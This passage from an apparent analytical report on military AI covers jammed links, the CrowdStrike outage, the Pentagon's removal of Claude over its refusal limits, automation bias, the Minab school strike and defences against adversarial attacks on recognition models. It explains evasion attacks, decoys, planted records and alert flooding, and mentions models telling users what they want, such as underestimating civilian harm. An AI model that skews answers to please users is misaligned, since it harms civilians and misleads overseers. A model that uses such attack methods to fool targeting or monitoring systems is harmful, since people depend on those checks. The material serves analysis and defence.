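where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the bandwidth in hertz, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. With a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 4 megabits per second, and a 20-megabyte picture takes 40 seconds to send. If a jammer makes the noise ten times as strong as the signal, the limit falls to about 0.14 megabits per second and the picture takes 19 minutes. Real radios do worse than this theoretical limit. A launcher could easily have driven away before the remote model received the picture.

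A unit that runs the recognition model on board only has to send the result. A label, a position and a confidence score fit into about 200 bytes, which would take roughly a hundredth of a second to send even on the jammed channel. Typed questions to a language model are also small, so a badly degraded link may still carry them.

Cables matter further back, where they connect distant headquarters and data centres. Iran's military has plans ready to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel start bombing the country again, according to a Reuters report cited in EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece’s largest solar projects*. Traffic can often take another route after a cut, but the remaining cables may not have enough spare capacity. Tae Oh, founder of the satellite internet company Spacecoin, told TechTarget that several cloud regions may rely on the same ground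 networks and gateways. If he is right, two distant data centres can share one point of failure, though he has a commercial interest in the claim.

Attacks on commercial links date back at least to the Spanish-American War. According to TechTarget, American forces attacked the lines of a British-owned telegraph company in Cuba on the grounds that the company carried military messages. It later sued, and a tribunal ruled for the United States.

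The obvious remedy is to run models locally, on a drone, a vehicle or a laptop, but memory is one limit on which models can run there. A language model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 800 gigabytes for the parameters alone, so it has to run on a group of specialised processors. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. The smaller model will usually contain less knowledge and reason less well, and compression reduces its accuracy somewhat. Recognition models are much smaller than language models, and some already run on attack drones.

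In the invented district, the remote model finds 90 of the 100 launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles. Suppose a smaller local model finds 80 and wrongly flags 2%. It raises 278 alerts, and its precision is 29%, compared with 48% for the remote model. But if the link works less than 89% of the time, the local model finds more launchers on average. A unit that has both can use the remote model whenever the link is up.

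A unit that runs its model locally also transmits less, which makes it harder for the enemy to locate, and a strike on a distant data centre doesn't stop it. But a unit that is cut off loses the rest of the shared picture. A recognition model needs only an image, but data fusion needs the other feeds. The unit has to work from whatever it last downloaded, which may include an outdated target list, and it won't receive updates that train the model to recognise a new paint pattern. Keeping the model on the equipment also means that an enemy who captures the equipment gets the model.

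### The CrowdStrike outage

The best civilian example of many computers failing at once came from a faulty software update rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows to watch for intrusions, sent the update to its customers. Computers that installed it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but a disproportionate share of them belonged to large organisations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some broadcasters went off the air.

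CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its software. The update made the program look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20, so the program read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The company's checks had missed the error. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

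An organisation with a spare server in another city gained nothing if the spare had installed the same update. A military force would have the same problem if its main and backup systems took their software from one channel at the same time. Classified networks are usually separate from the public internet, which may delay a bad update long enough for someone to notice the fault. The separation also slows repairs, because technicians have to bring the corrected version across the same barrier.

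### The Pentagon and Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a military can lose access to a model that still works. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified American networks, and Claude was the language model in Maven. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who described the department as "single-threaded on one vendor", has since said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. In an interview reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he said the chosen supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

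During contract negotiations, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger troops and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful military operations its software will support, and that lives could be lost if a model refused a request during an operation.

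On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. A formal determination followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

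The Pentagon missed its late-August target. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including in military operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The government technology publication MeriTalk received the same statement.

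Michael and the BBC's sources can hardly both be right about Maven, unless he meant its main functions and they had seen remnants. Michael is a party to the dispute, and most of the BBC's sources are unnamed, though they include contractors and former officials who worked on military AI.

#### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case applies only to an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a product, and she found that a company enforcing limits in its contract in good faith didn't qualify as one.

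On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

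Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, but they conflict on free speech. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court saw a disagreement over contract terms and found no proven link between the government's actions and anything the company had said.

In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree because of how it had treated three earlier cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

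#### Could a supplier switch the model off?

The court record distinguishes two ways a supplier might stop a model from working, which are interfering with it after delivery and putting a change into a future update. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the version of Claude already deployed, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That fits how closed networks work, since a supplier with no connection to the servers can't change what runs on them. The court relied partly on the possibility that Anthropic could change the model through a future update.

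A model may also refuse a request because of its training. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems. The evidence also included Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. A learned refusal is an awkward kind of outage because the rest of the system still works and the refusal may appear only when someone makes an unusual request. The Pentagon could test for such refusals in advance, but no set of test questions covers every operation. Replacing Claude wouldn't remove the problem, because other companies also train their models to refuse some requests.

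There is no public account of a military operation that failed because Claude refused a task, or because the Pentagon was removing it.

Governments can also interrupt access to a model for reasons unrelated to the armed forces. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho. It is unclear whether this affected any copies on military networks. For an ordinary customer who depended on either model, those 18 days alone would have cut the year's availability to 95%.

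### Why replacing Claude took seven months

Palantir says its software can work with many models. On a commercial network, a customer can pick one from a catalogue. The Pentagon still needed more than seven months after the order of 27 February before it stated that it had stopped using Claude.

Michael explained, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that adding a model to a classified system is "not just putting your software on a public cloud and having it work". A closed network can't reach a model over the internet, so the supplier has to deliver a copy that runs on computers inside the network, and those computers need enough of the right processors. Security officials then have to examine the new software and accept the risk of running it. The Pentagon also had to sign up new suppliers. By 1 May it had agreements with eight companies, including xAI and Google, to use their products on classified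 systems, but installing those products is a separate step.

Once the new model is running, the staff has to adapt everything built around the old one. Maven users can create their own assistants and functions that rely on a language model. The instructions for these tools may depend on undocumented Claude behaviour, such as how it formats a list of coordinates or handles conflicting reports. A new model may give better answers on average and still break a function that depends on the old format.

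Testing for such changes takes time because serious errors should be rare. Suppose Claude made a mistake in 2% of summaries and its replacement makes one in 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need to check about 1,100 summaries from each model. They would need a similar number for every other task they wanted to test as thoroughly.

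Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were "not just plug and play". That is probably right, but it may not fully explain the delay. The BBC's sources said Claude was considered critical for sorting through large amounts of information and officials were worried about moving to other tools. The armed forces were also fighting a war for part of that time, and some users may have wanted to keep a tool they relied on. The BBC found no official reason for the missed deadline.

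Michael says that Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than either. User satisfaction is a weak measure of accuracy, especially when it is reported by the official who oversaw the change. Still, with several models already installed, the Pentagon could lose one supplier without starting from nothing. To switch models at short notice, it would have to keep testing each important function on at least two of them, even while the first was working well.

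## Human review, misplaced trust and suspicion of tampering

People still approve the strikes, whichever models a force uses. A reviewer can stop a bad strike only if they notice something is wrong, and many of the errors described so far are not visible in the image on the screen.

### What the image can reveal

| Error | What the reviewer sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A truck labelled as a launcher | A truck | The image itself |
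| A printed sheet that triggers a detection | A coloured sheet | The image itself |
| A good decoy | An apparent launcher | A different kind of sensor |
| A wrong position | A real launcher | A second source for the coordinates |
| A stale record | A building listed as military | A recent image, or the record's history |
| A forged report | A plausible sentence | The original document and how the staff got it |
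| A missed launcher | Nothing | A search of images the model didn't flag |

Only the first two rows describe errors that a careful reviewer can catch by looking at the image. To catch most of the others, the reviewer has to look for evidence that isn't on the screen, with no sign that this particular target needs the extra check.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, distinguishes between classifiers and language models. If a classifier reports a tank, an operator can check the sensor data for it, although he concedes that this is harder than it sounds. A language model's output may concern an enemy's intentions or a plan's likely success, and there is often nothing to compare it with. Even the outcome may not show whether the output was sound, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have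 rested on a coincidence in the data.

Officers then tend to judge the output by whether it fits their experience. Pfaff warns that this can reinforce their biases, and it may have helped the false report about the Chinese ship.

### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave people an appropriate degree of judgment over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate" in terms of review time or a list of things to check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out a larger gap, which is that the directive covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software has escaped much scrutiny because people assume it preserves human judgment.

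Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, and the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military. But a person can formally meet the selection requirement by clicking "accept" after two seconds.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support software. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. They would also preserve readable records of how the software reached its output, and have lawyers review the software itself as a "means or method of warfare". Naming an accountable officer takes little effort, but carefully reviewing every target at every stage could take a great many people.

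### Seconds per target

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 reviewers share them equally. Each reviewer gets 50, which leaves 72 seconds for each one. In general,

seconds per check = 3,600 × reviewers / (recommendations per hour × checks per recommendation).

If two people have to check every recommendation, each has 36 seconds per recommendation. That is enough time to compare a label with a picture, but usually not to find out when somebody last updated the record or where a sentence in a summary came from. If a thorough check takes ten minutes, the force needs 167 reviewers on duty to check each recommendation once, and several times that many in total to cover nights and rest.

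The rate of 1,000 an hour is only an Army aspiration. GZERO Media's figure for Maven is 5,000 targets a day, or about 208 an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers working around the clock would have nearly six minutes per target, but the figure describes how many targets the system could process, not how many were reviewed. American forces struck just over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which would give the same 20 reviewers almost half an hour per target. This isn't an estimate of actual review time, since planners had studied many of the targets beforehand and nobody has published the number of reviewers.

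Giving reviewers more time helps only with errors they can detect. In the invented district, the model raises 189 alerts, 99 of them false. Suppose 20 of the false alerts come from good decoys or stale records, and reviewers never reject a real launcher.

| Share of detectable errors caught | False targets approved | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 48% |
| Half | about 60 | 60% |
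| 90% | about 28 | 76% |
| All | 20 | 82% |

Raising the catch rate from half to 90% would be well worth the extra staff. But even perfect reviewers would approve the 20 errors they can't see, and an enemy would prefer tricks that add to those 20.

### Automation bias

Even reviewers who have enough time to check a machine's output may accept it without doing so adequately. This tendency, called automation bias, can persist when contradictory evidence is available. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places the main risk of military AI in how people use and over-rely on the systems, rather than in the technology itself.

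In the classic military case of misplaced trust, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for that classification were too broad, and the battery received no signal from the jet identifying it as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

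The Patriot crew had no picture of the aircraft to compare with the system's label, so although no enemy deception was involved, they faced roughly the same problem as a reviewer with a forged report. They also believed a missile was coming at them, which made waiting much harder than it is for staff choosing targets from a list.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) present case studies of Army and Navy air-defence incidents, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that training, design and organisational procedures can reduce it.

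Case studies start from accidents, so they can't show how often people over-trust machines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question in a security setting. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance and gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. Participants got help from a human or an AI, described as either highly competent or less so.

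People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge trusted it too much. This excessive trust levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task and how the helper was described also affected the answers.

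This is discouraging for a force that has just given a targeting platform to tens of thousands of new users, because a short course might move people from mild distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained analysts may check more, or they may check less after seeing a thousand correct labels in a row. The artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" suggests that they check less, but he is only one person. Horowitz (2026) expects that automation bias may decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI.

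Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be worse when software condenses several steps of analysis into one recommendation, because the reviewer has fewer intermediate results to question. They add that a model may produce the answers its users want, for instance by underestimating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Officers who rarely assess targets themselves may also lose the ability to do so, and then be unable to check the software even when they suspect it.

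### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. An early report by Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more. Nobody has alleged that an enemy manipulated the targeting, but a false entry planted by an enemy could have passed through the same process.

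Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They spoke to Bloomberg, whose report appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American records still classified it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

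At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Staff looked at the building again in later years but did not correct that database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

It is less clear which images the targeting staff used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that they relied on images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images of that age would date from around 2019, when the playground was already visible in commercial pictures. The staff's images may have been older than reported, a problem that newer ones would fix. Or the staff may have had a picture of the school and not recognised it, which a newer image would not necessarily fix.

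The outdated record went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the school came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours on target lists, work that took several minutes in Maven. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data.

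Each side could therefore believe that the other was checking. Automation bias usually means trusting an answer the machine gave, but here people seem to have trusted a check the machine never made and taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

Several other safeguards failed or were missing. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review targets, but if they all work from one outdated record, their checks are no more independent than those of headquarters that share one model. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval headquarters will assess the attack on that basis, even if the building now has another use.

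A civilian-harm team might have provided a more independent check. These teams map the civilians around a target and look for less risky ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90% across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners decided not to involve them. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have exposed the error.

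How much AI contributed remains uncertain. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also unknown whether a model ranked the school, what Maven displayed about the age of the record, and how long anyone examined it. Defense One argues that Claude served mainly as an interface to other parts of Maven and did not recommend targets directly. According to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon did not answer publicly.

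Defense One also infers from the strike that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could validate it. The investigation's findings partly support this, since officials say the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. But the record had been wrong for about nine years, and people working without that time pressure had failed to correct it. The rush removed a last chance to notice the error, though staff using the same database might still have approved the strike if they had had another week.

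UN investigators concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond negligence". In their report, which isn't binding, they also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another that day were war crimes, specifically indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

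The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. Until the report is released, the account of AI's part relies on officials who may prefer to blame software and a supplier with a strong interest in avoiding that conclusion.

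Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check could have helped at Minab if it had had access to the 2019 note. But it also gives an enemy a new way to deceive Maven. If signs of civilian use disqualify a target, an enemy could paint a playground beside a building full of launchers, or plant a register entry that lists the building as a school.

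### Flooding reviewers and undermining confidence

Minab shows the harm of checking too little, but an enemy can also benefit from overloading reviewers with false alerts. Suppose the 20 reviewers from the earlier illustration take ten minutes per alert. Together they can handle 120 an hour, so they keep up when 100 arrive. If an enemy then causes 60 extra false alerts an hour, the backlog grows by 40 an hour and reaches 240 after six hours. A launcher flagged then will wait two hours for a reviewer, by which time it may be gone.

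The staff has no good way to respond. It can cut each check to seven and a half minutes, but this lets more errors through. It can raise the score at which the software shows an alert, but this also hides real targets to which the model gave low scores. Or it can leave some alerts unchecked, but then the enemy's false alerts displace real ones. The attack works even if reviewers reject every false alert, as long as the fakes take time to reject.

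An enemy can also make officers doubt a system that still works. In the invented district, suppose the staff learns that the enemy has added 20 false alerts to the original 189. Precision falls from 48% to 43%, which justifies only slightly more caution. But if the discovery makes reviewers dismiss 40% of the real launchers, the force approves strikes on 54 launchers instead of 90. To get the same result with camouflage, the enemy would have to hide 36 launchers that the model would otherwise find.

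The enemy could falsely claim to have planted the alerts, or publicise an ordinary error as proof of a successful attack. Such claims would probably convince officers who know only the academic papers, which, as Zhang and colleagues argued, overstate the danger from attacks that hide objects.

Distrust is sometimes justified. An officer who stopped trusting Maven's records after Minab would have had a good reason. But it is hard to distrust only the part that failed. An error in one database is weak evidence of whether a recognition model can find launchers, and a staff that abandoned the model because of that error would lose its detections without correcting the record.

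### Sabotage or error after a wrongful strike

Doubts about a system affect governments as well as targeting staff. *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office published in September 2026, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI could make conflict between states more likely or harder to contain.

They found that AI that is vulnerable, or merely seen as vulnerable, undermines the credibility of British defence. An enemy may be less deterred by a force whose targeting it thinks it can corrupt, and an ally may hesitate to rely on that force or share data with it. They also found that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first or takes the offensive. Such scenarios can show that a danger is plausible, but not how likely it is.

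The finding most relevant to a wrongful strike is that a deliberate attack can look like an ordinary malfunction, since AI models also fail without interference. Even if investigators establish that someone tampered with a system, they may not know who did it. According to RAND, the spread of the technology to non-state groups adds to the list of suspects.

Suppose honest faults cause nine wrongful strikes for each one caused by tampering. After a strike, investigators find an outdated entry in the database. If tampering and neglect are equally likely to leave such an entry, the chance of tampering stays at 10%. Suppose they then find that someone changed the entry from an account whose owner was on leave, and that this is 30 times as likely if there was tampering. The odds of tampering rise from 1-to-9 to 30-to-9, or about 77%. Investigators can find this evidence only if the system's logs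 record it. The Army could not see what users were doing on its early NGC2 prototype, so investigators there might not have been able to raise their estimate above 10%.

A careful saboteur would also withhold true information rather than insert false information. The evidence at Minab points to years of neglect, but an insider who kept one correction out of the main database would leave the same stale record. Investigators would then have to explain why the correction never reached the database.

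They would also need time. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school, but the inquiry into why took months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off a related intelligence review. A government in a crisis may have to act within days. It may mistake its own error for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing, or mistake sabotage for an error and keep using a compromised system. The country that lost its citizens may believe neither explanation, since blaming outdated data or tampering is convenient for the side that fired.

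The Atlantic Council is less worried about escalation. Its report on NATO concludes that escalation thresholds will continue to depend on damage and casualties, not on whether a system uses AI. This is compatible with RAND's concern, because the number of dead may determine how strongly a government wants to respond, but the government still has to decide whom to hold responsible. The Atlantic Council also agrees that fast and opaque systems leave more room for miscalculation. Homeland Security Newswire describes the same risk for the attacker, who may corrupt an opponent's data intending only to fool its targeting, but end up causing civilian deaths and escalation.

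RAND recommends that governments investigate significant incidents, share what they learn with allies, and agree on red lines and communication channels with adversaries before a crisis. Those channels would help only if the other side believed what it heard. A state with a record of promptly publishing its mistakes would be easier to believe when it said a strike was an accident, which is a practical argument against the long delay over Minab.

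The worst confusion could involve nuclear weapons. Some states use the same sensors, links and headquarters for conventional and nuclear forces. RAND warns that an attack on a conventional command system could therefore accidentally hit part of a nuclear one, and the victim might think someone was trying to disarm it. SIPRI adds that AI used outside nuclear systems can also shorten the time leaders have to decide. Horowitz expects the danger to depend mainly on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The more confident it is, he argues, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

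## Testing and defences

Reviewers can't see most of the errors an enemy might plant, so armed forces also need technical defences. Researchers have proposed many, and most did well in their inventors' own tests. But those tests usually used existing attacks, whereas an enemy would study the defence and design a new attack to get around it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. Machine learning researchers make a similar assumption in adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tailors the attack to it.

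In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each one claimed it would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

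The four-pixel launcher model from earlier shows why obscuring the gradient doesn't help. Suppose a defender rounds every brightness to the nearest tenth before the model scores the image. A tiny change to a pixel no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to alter the image. But the model's weights haven't changed, so an attacker who ignores the rounding gets the same altered image as before, with brightnesses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. These are already tenths, so rounding doesn't change them, and the score is still −0.4.

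Athalye and colleagues used a more general version of this trick. They ran each defence normally, but calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of the step that blocked it. If a defence altered the image at random, they averaged over many random draws, much as a patch designer averages over many views.

They also listed five warning signs that a defence merely obscures the gradient. One is that attackers who can't use the gradient do better than attackers who can. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list doesn't catch every defence that obscures the gradient.

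### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, a defence against evasion attacks, survived the 2018 tests best. On a standard set of small photographs, the strongest attack still left the model with 47% accuracy. During training, the developer attacks the model over and over and teaches it the correct answers for the altered images:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) over all *d* no larger than *e* ].

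Here *θ* stands for the internal parameters of the model *f*. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's calculation described earlier, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. Training is slow because the developer has to recalculate the attack as the model changes, since the image that best fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one.

*ARMOR*, the radar recognition study, reports results for three models trained this way. The attacker had full knowledge of each model and could change every pixel by up to eight brightness levels out of 255.

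| Model | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, attacked | Ships, no attack | Ships, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 98% | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| AlexNet | 92% | 75% | 45% | 39% |
| Two-Stream | 95% | 84% | 52% | 42% |

For vehicles, these are respectable results against a strong attacker, though even the best model made three times as many errors under attack. The ship models, which had only 500 training images for five types of ship, were wrong about half the time even without an attacker. All the scores come from models with adversarial training, so they don't show how much the training helped.

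The vehicle task was also fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the vehicle is always in the centre of such cropped radar images, and that systems can exceed 99% accuracy on them. If so, adversarial training may have lowered these models' accuracy on ordinary images by several points.

The bigger limitation of adversarial training is that it covers only the kind of change the developer chose. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited protection against changes measured in another way. Metal reflectors, for example, produce a few very bright spots rather than a faint pattern over the whole image. In the RAND experiment, retraining on pictures of reflectors restored a model's score, but nobody rearranged the reflectors to fool the retrained model, as an enemy could. Adversarial training also doesn't protect against a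 good decoy, a false position or a backdoor.

The *ARMOR* results include some good news for small units that run a model on their own equipment. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank one vehicle model to about an eighteenth of its size, and its accuracy under attack fell by only 2.3 points.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer, so the developer doesn't have to guess which attack the enemy will use. For the four-pixel model the proof takes one line. The sizes of its weights add up to 8, so changing every pixel by *e* can move the score by at most 8*e*. The original image scores 0.4, and the label is therefore safe as long as

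8*e* < 0.4, or *e* < 0.05.

The attack that succeeded used 0.1, which is outside the bound.

Large models need other methods. In randomised smoothing, the developer adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the label the model gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the model gives that label on at least a share *p* of noisy copies, the label can't change for any alteration smaller than

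*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58.

The guarantee does not cover a printed patch, since even turning one pixel from black to white is a larger change than it allows. Researchers have developed separate certificates for patches, but these assume a maximum patch size, and an enemy who knows that limit can print a larger patch. A certificate also shows only that the model's answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

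### Requiring a camera and a radar to agree

Cross-checking between sensors works against a wider range of tricks, including plain decoys as well as patches printed for a camera.

Suppose a decoy launcher fools the camera's recognition model 80% of the time and the radar's 20% of the time, and the force accepts a target only if both report a launcher. The chance that the decoy gets through is

chance of fooling the radar × chance of fooling the camera when the radar is also fooled.

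If 20% of decoys fool the radar and 80% fool the camera, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% will fool both, provided the failures are independent. They may well not be. A decoy solid enough to fool a radar is probably full-sized and carefully built, so it may nearly always fool the camera too. Close to 20% would then fool both, and the camera would add almost nothing. If the enemy improves the decoys until 70% fool the radar, between 50% and 70% will fool both, depending on how the failures overlap.

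The rule also causes the system to miss real targets. The invented district has 100 launchers, 9,900 other vehicles and, in this case, 100 decoys. The camera's model finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. Suppose the radar's model finds 80% and wrongly flags 2%, and all errors are independent.

| Rule | Launchers found | Decoys accepted | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
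|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90 | 80 | 99 | 33% |
| Radar alone | 80 | 20 | 198 | 27% |
| Both must agree | 72 | 16 | 2 | 80% |
| Either is enough | 98 | 84 | 295 | 21% |

Requiring the sensors to agree raises precision from 33% to 80% but increases the number of missed launchers from 10 to 28. It also makes hiding easier, since the enemy has to defeat only one sensor. If nets hide half of the launchers that the camera would otherwise find, the force finds 36 launchers when both sensors must detect them and 89 when either sensor is enough.

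A force could use the loose rule to decide what to examine further and the strict rule to decide what it may strike. In this district, reviewers would then have to resolve 387 disagreements, 26 of which involve real launchers.

A majority vote among three sensors can still give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, but two of the three failed to recognise a woman walking her bicycle across the road, so a vote would have failed too. The software also reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded its record of her movement each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep tracking an object when its label changes. They base this advice on an accident investigation, not on a test against decoys.

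Two sensors on the same drone usually share its navigation receiver. If that receiver gives the wrong position, both sensors can classify an object as a launcher but place it 400 metres from its true location.

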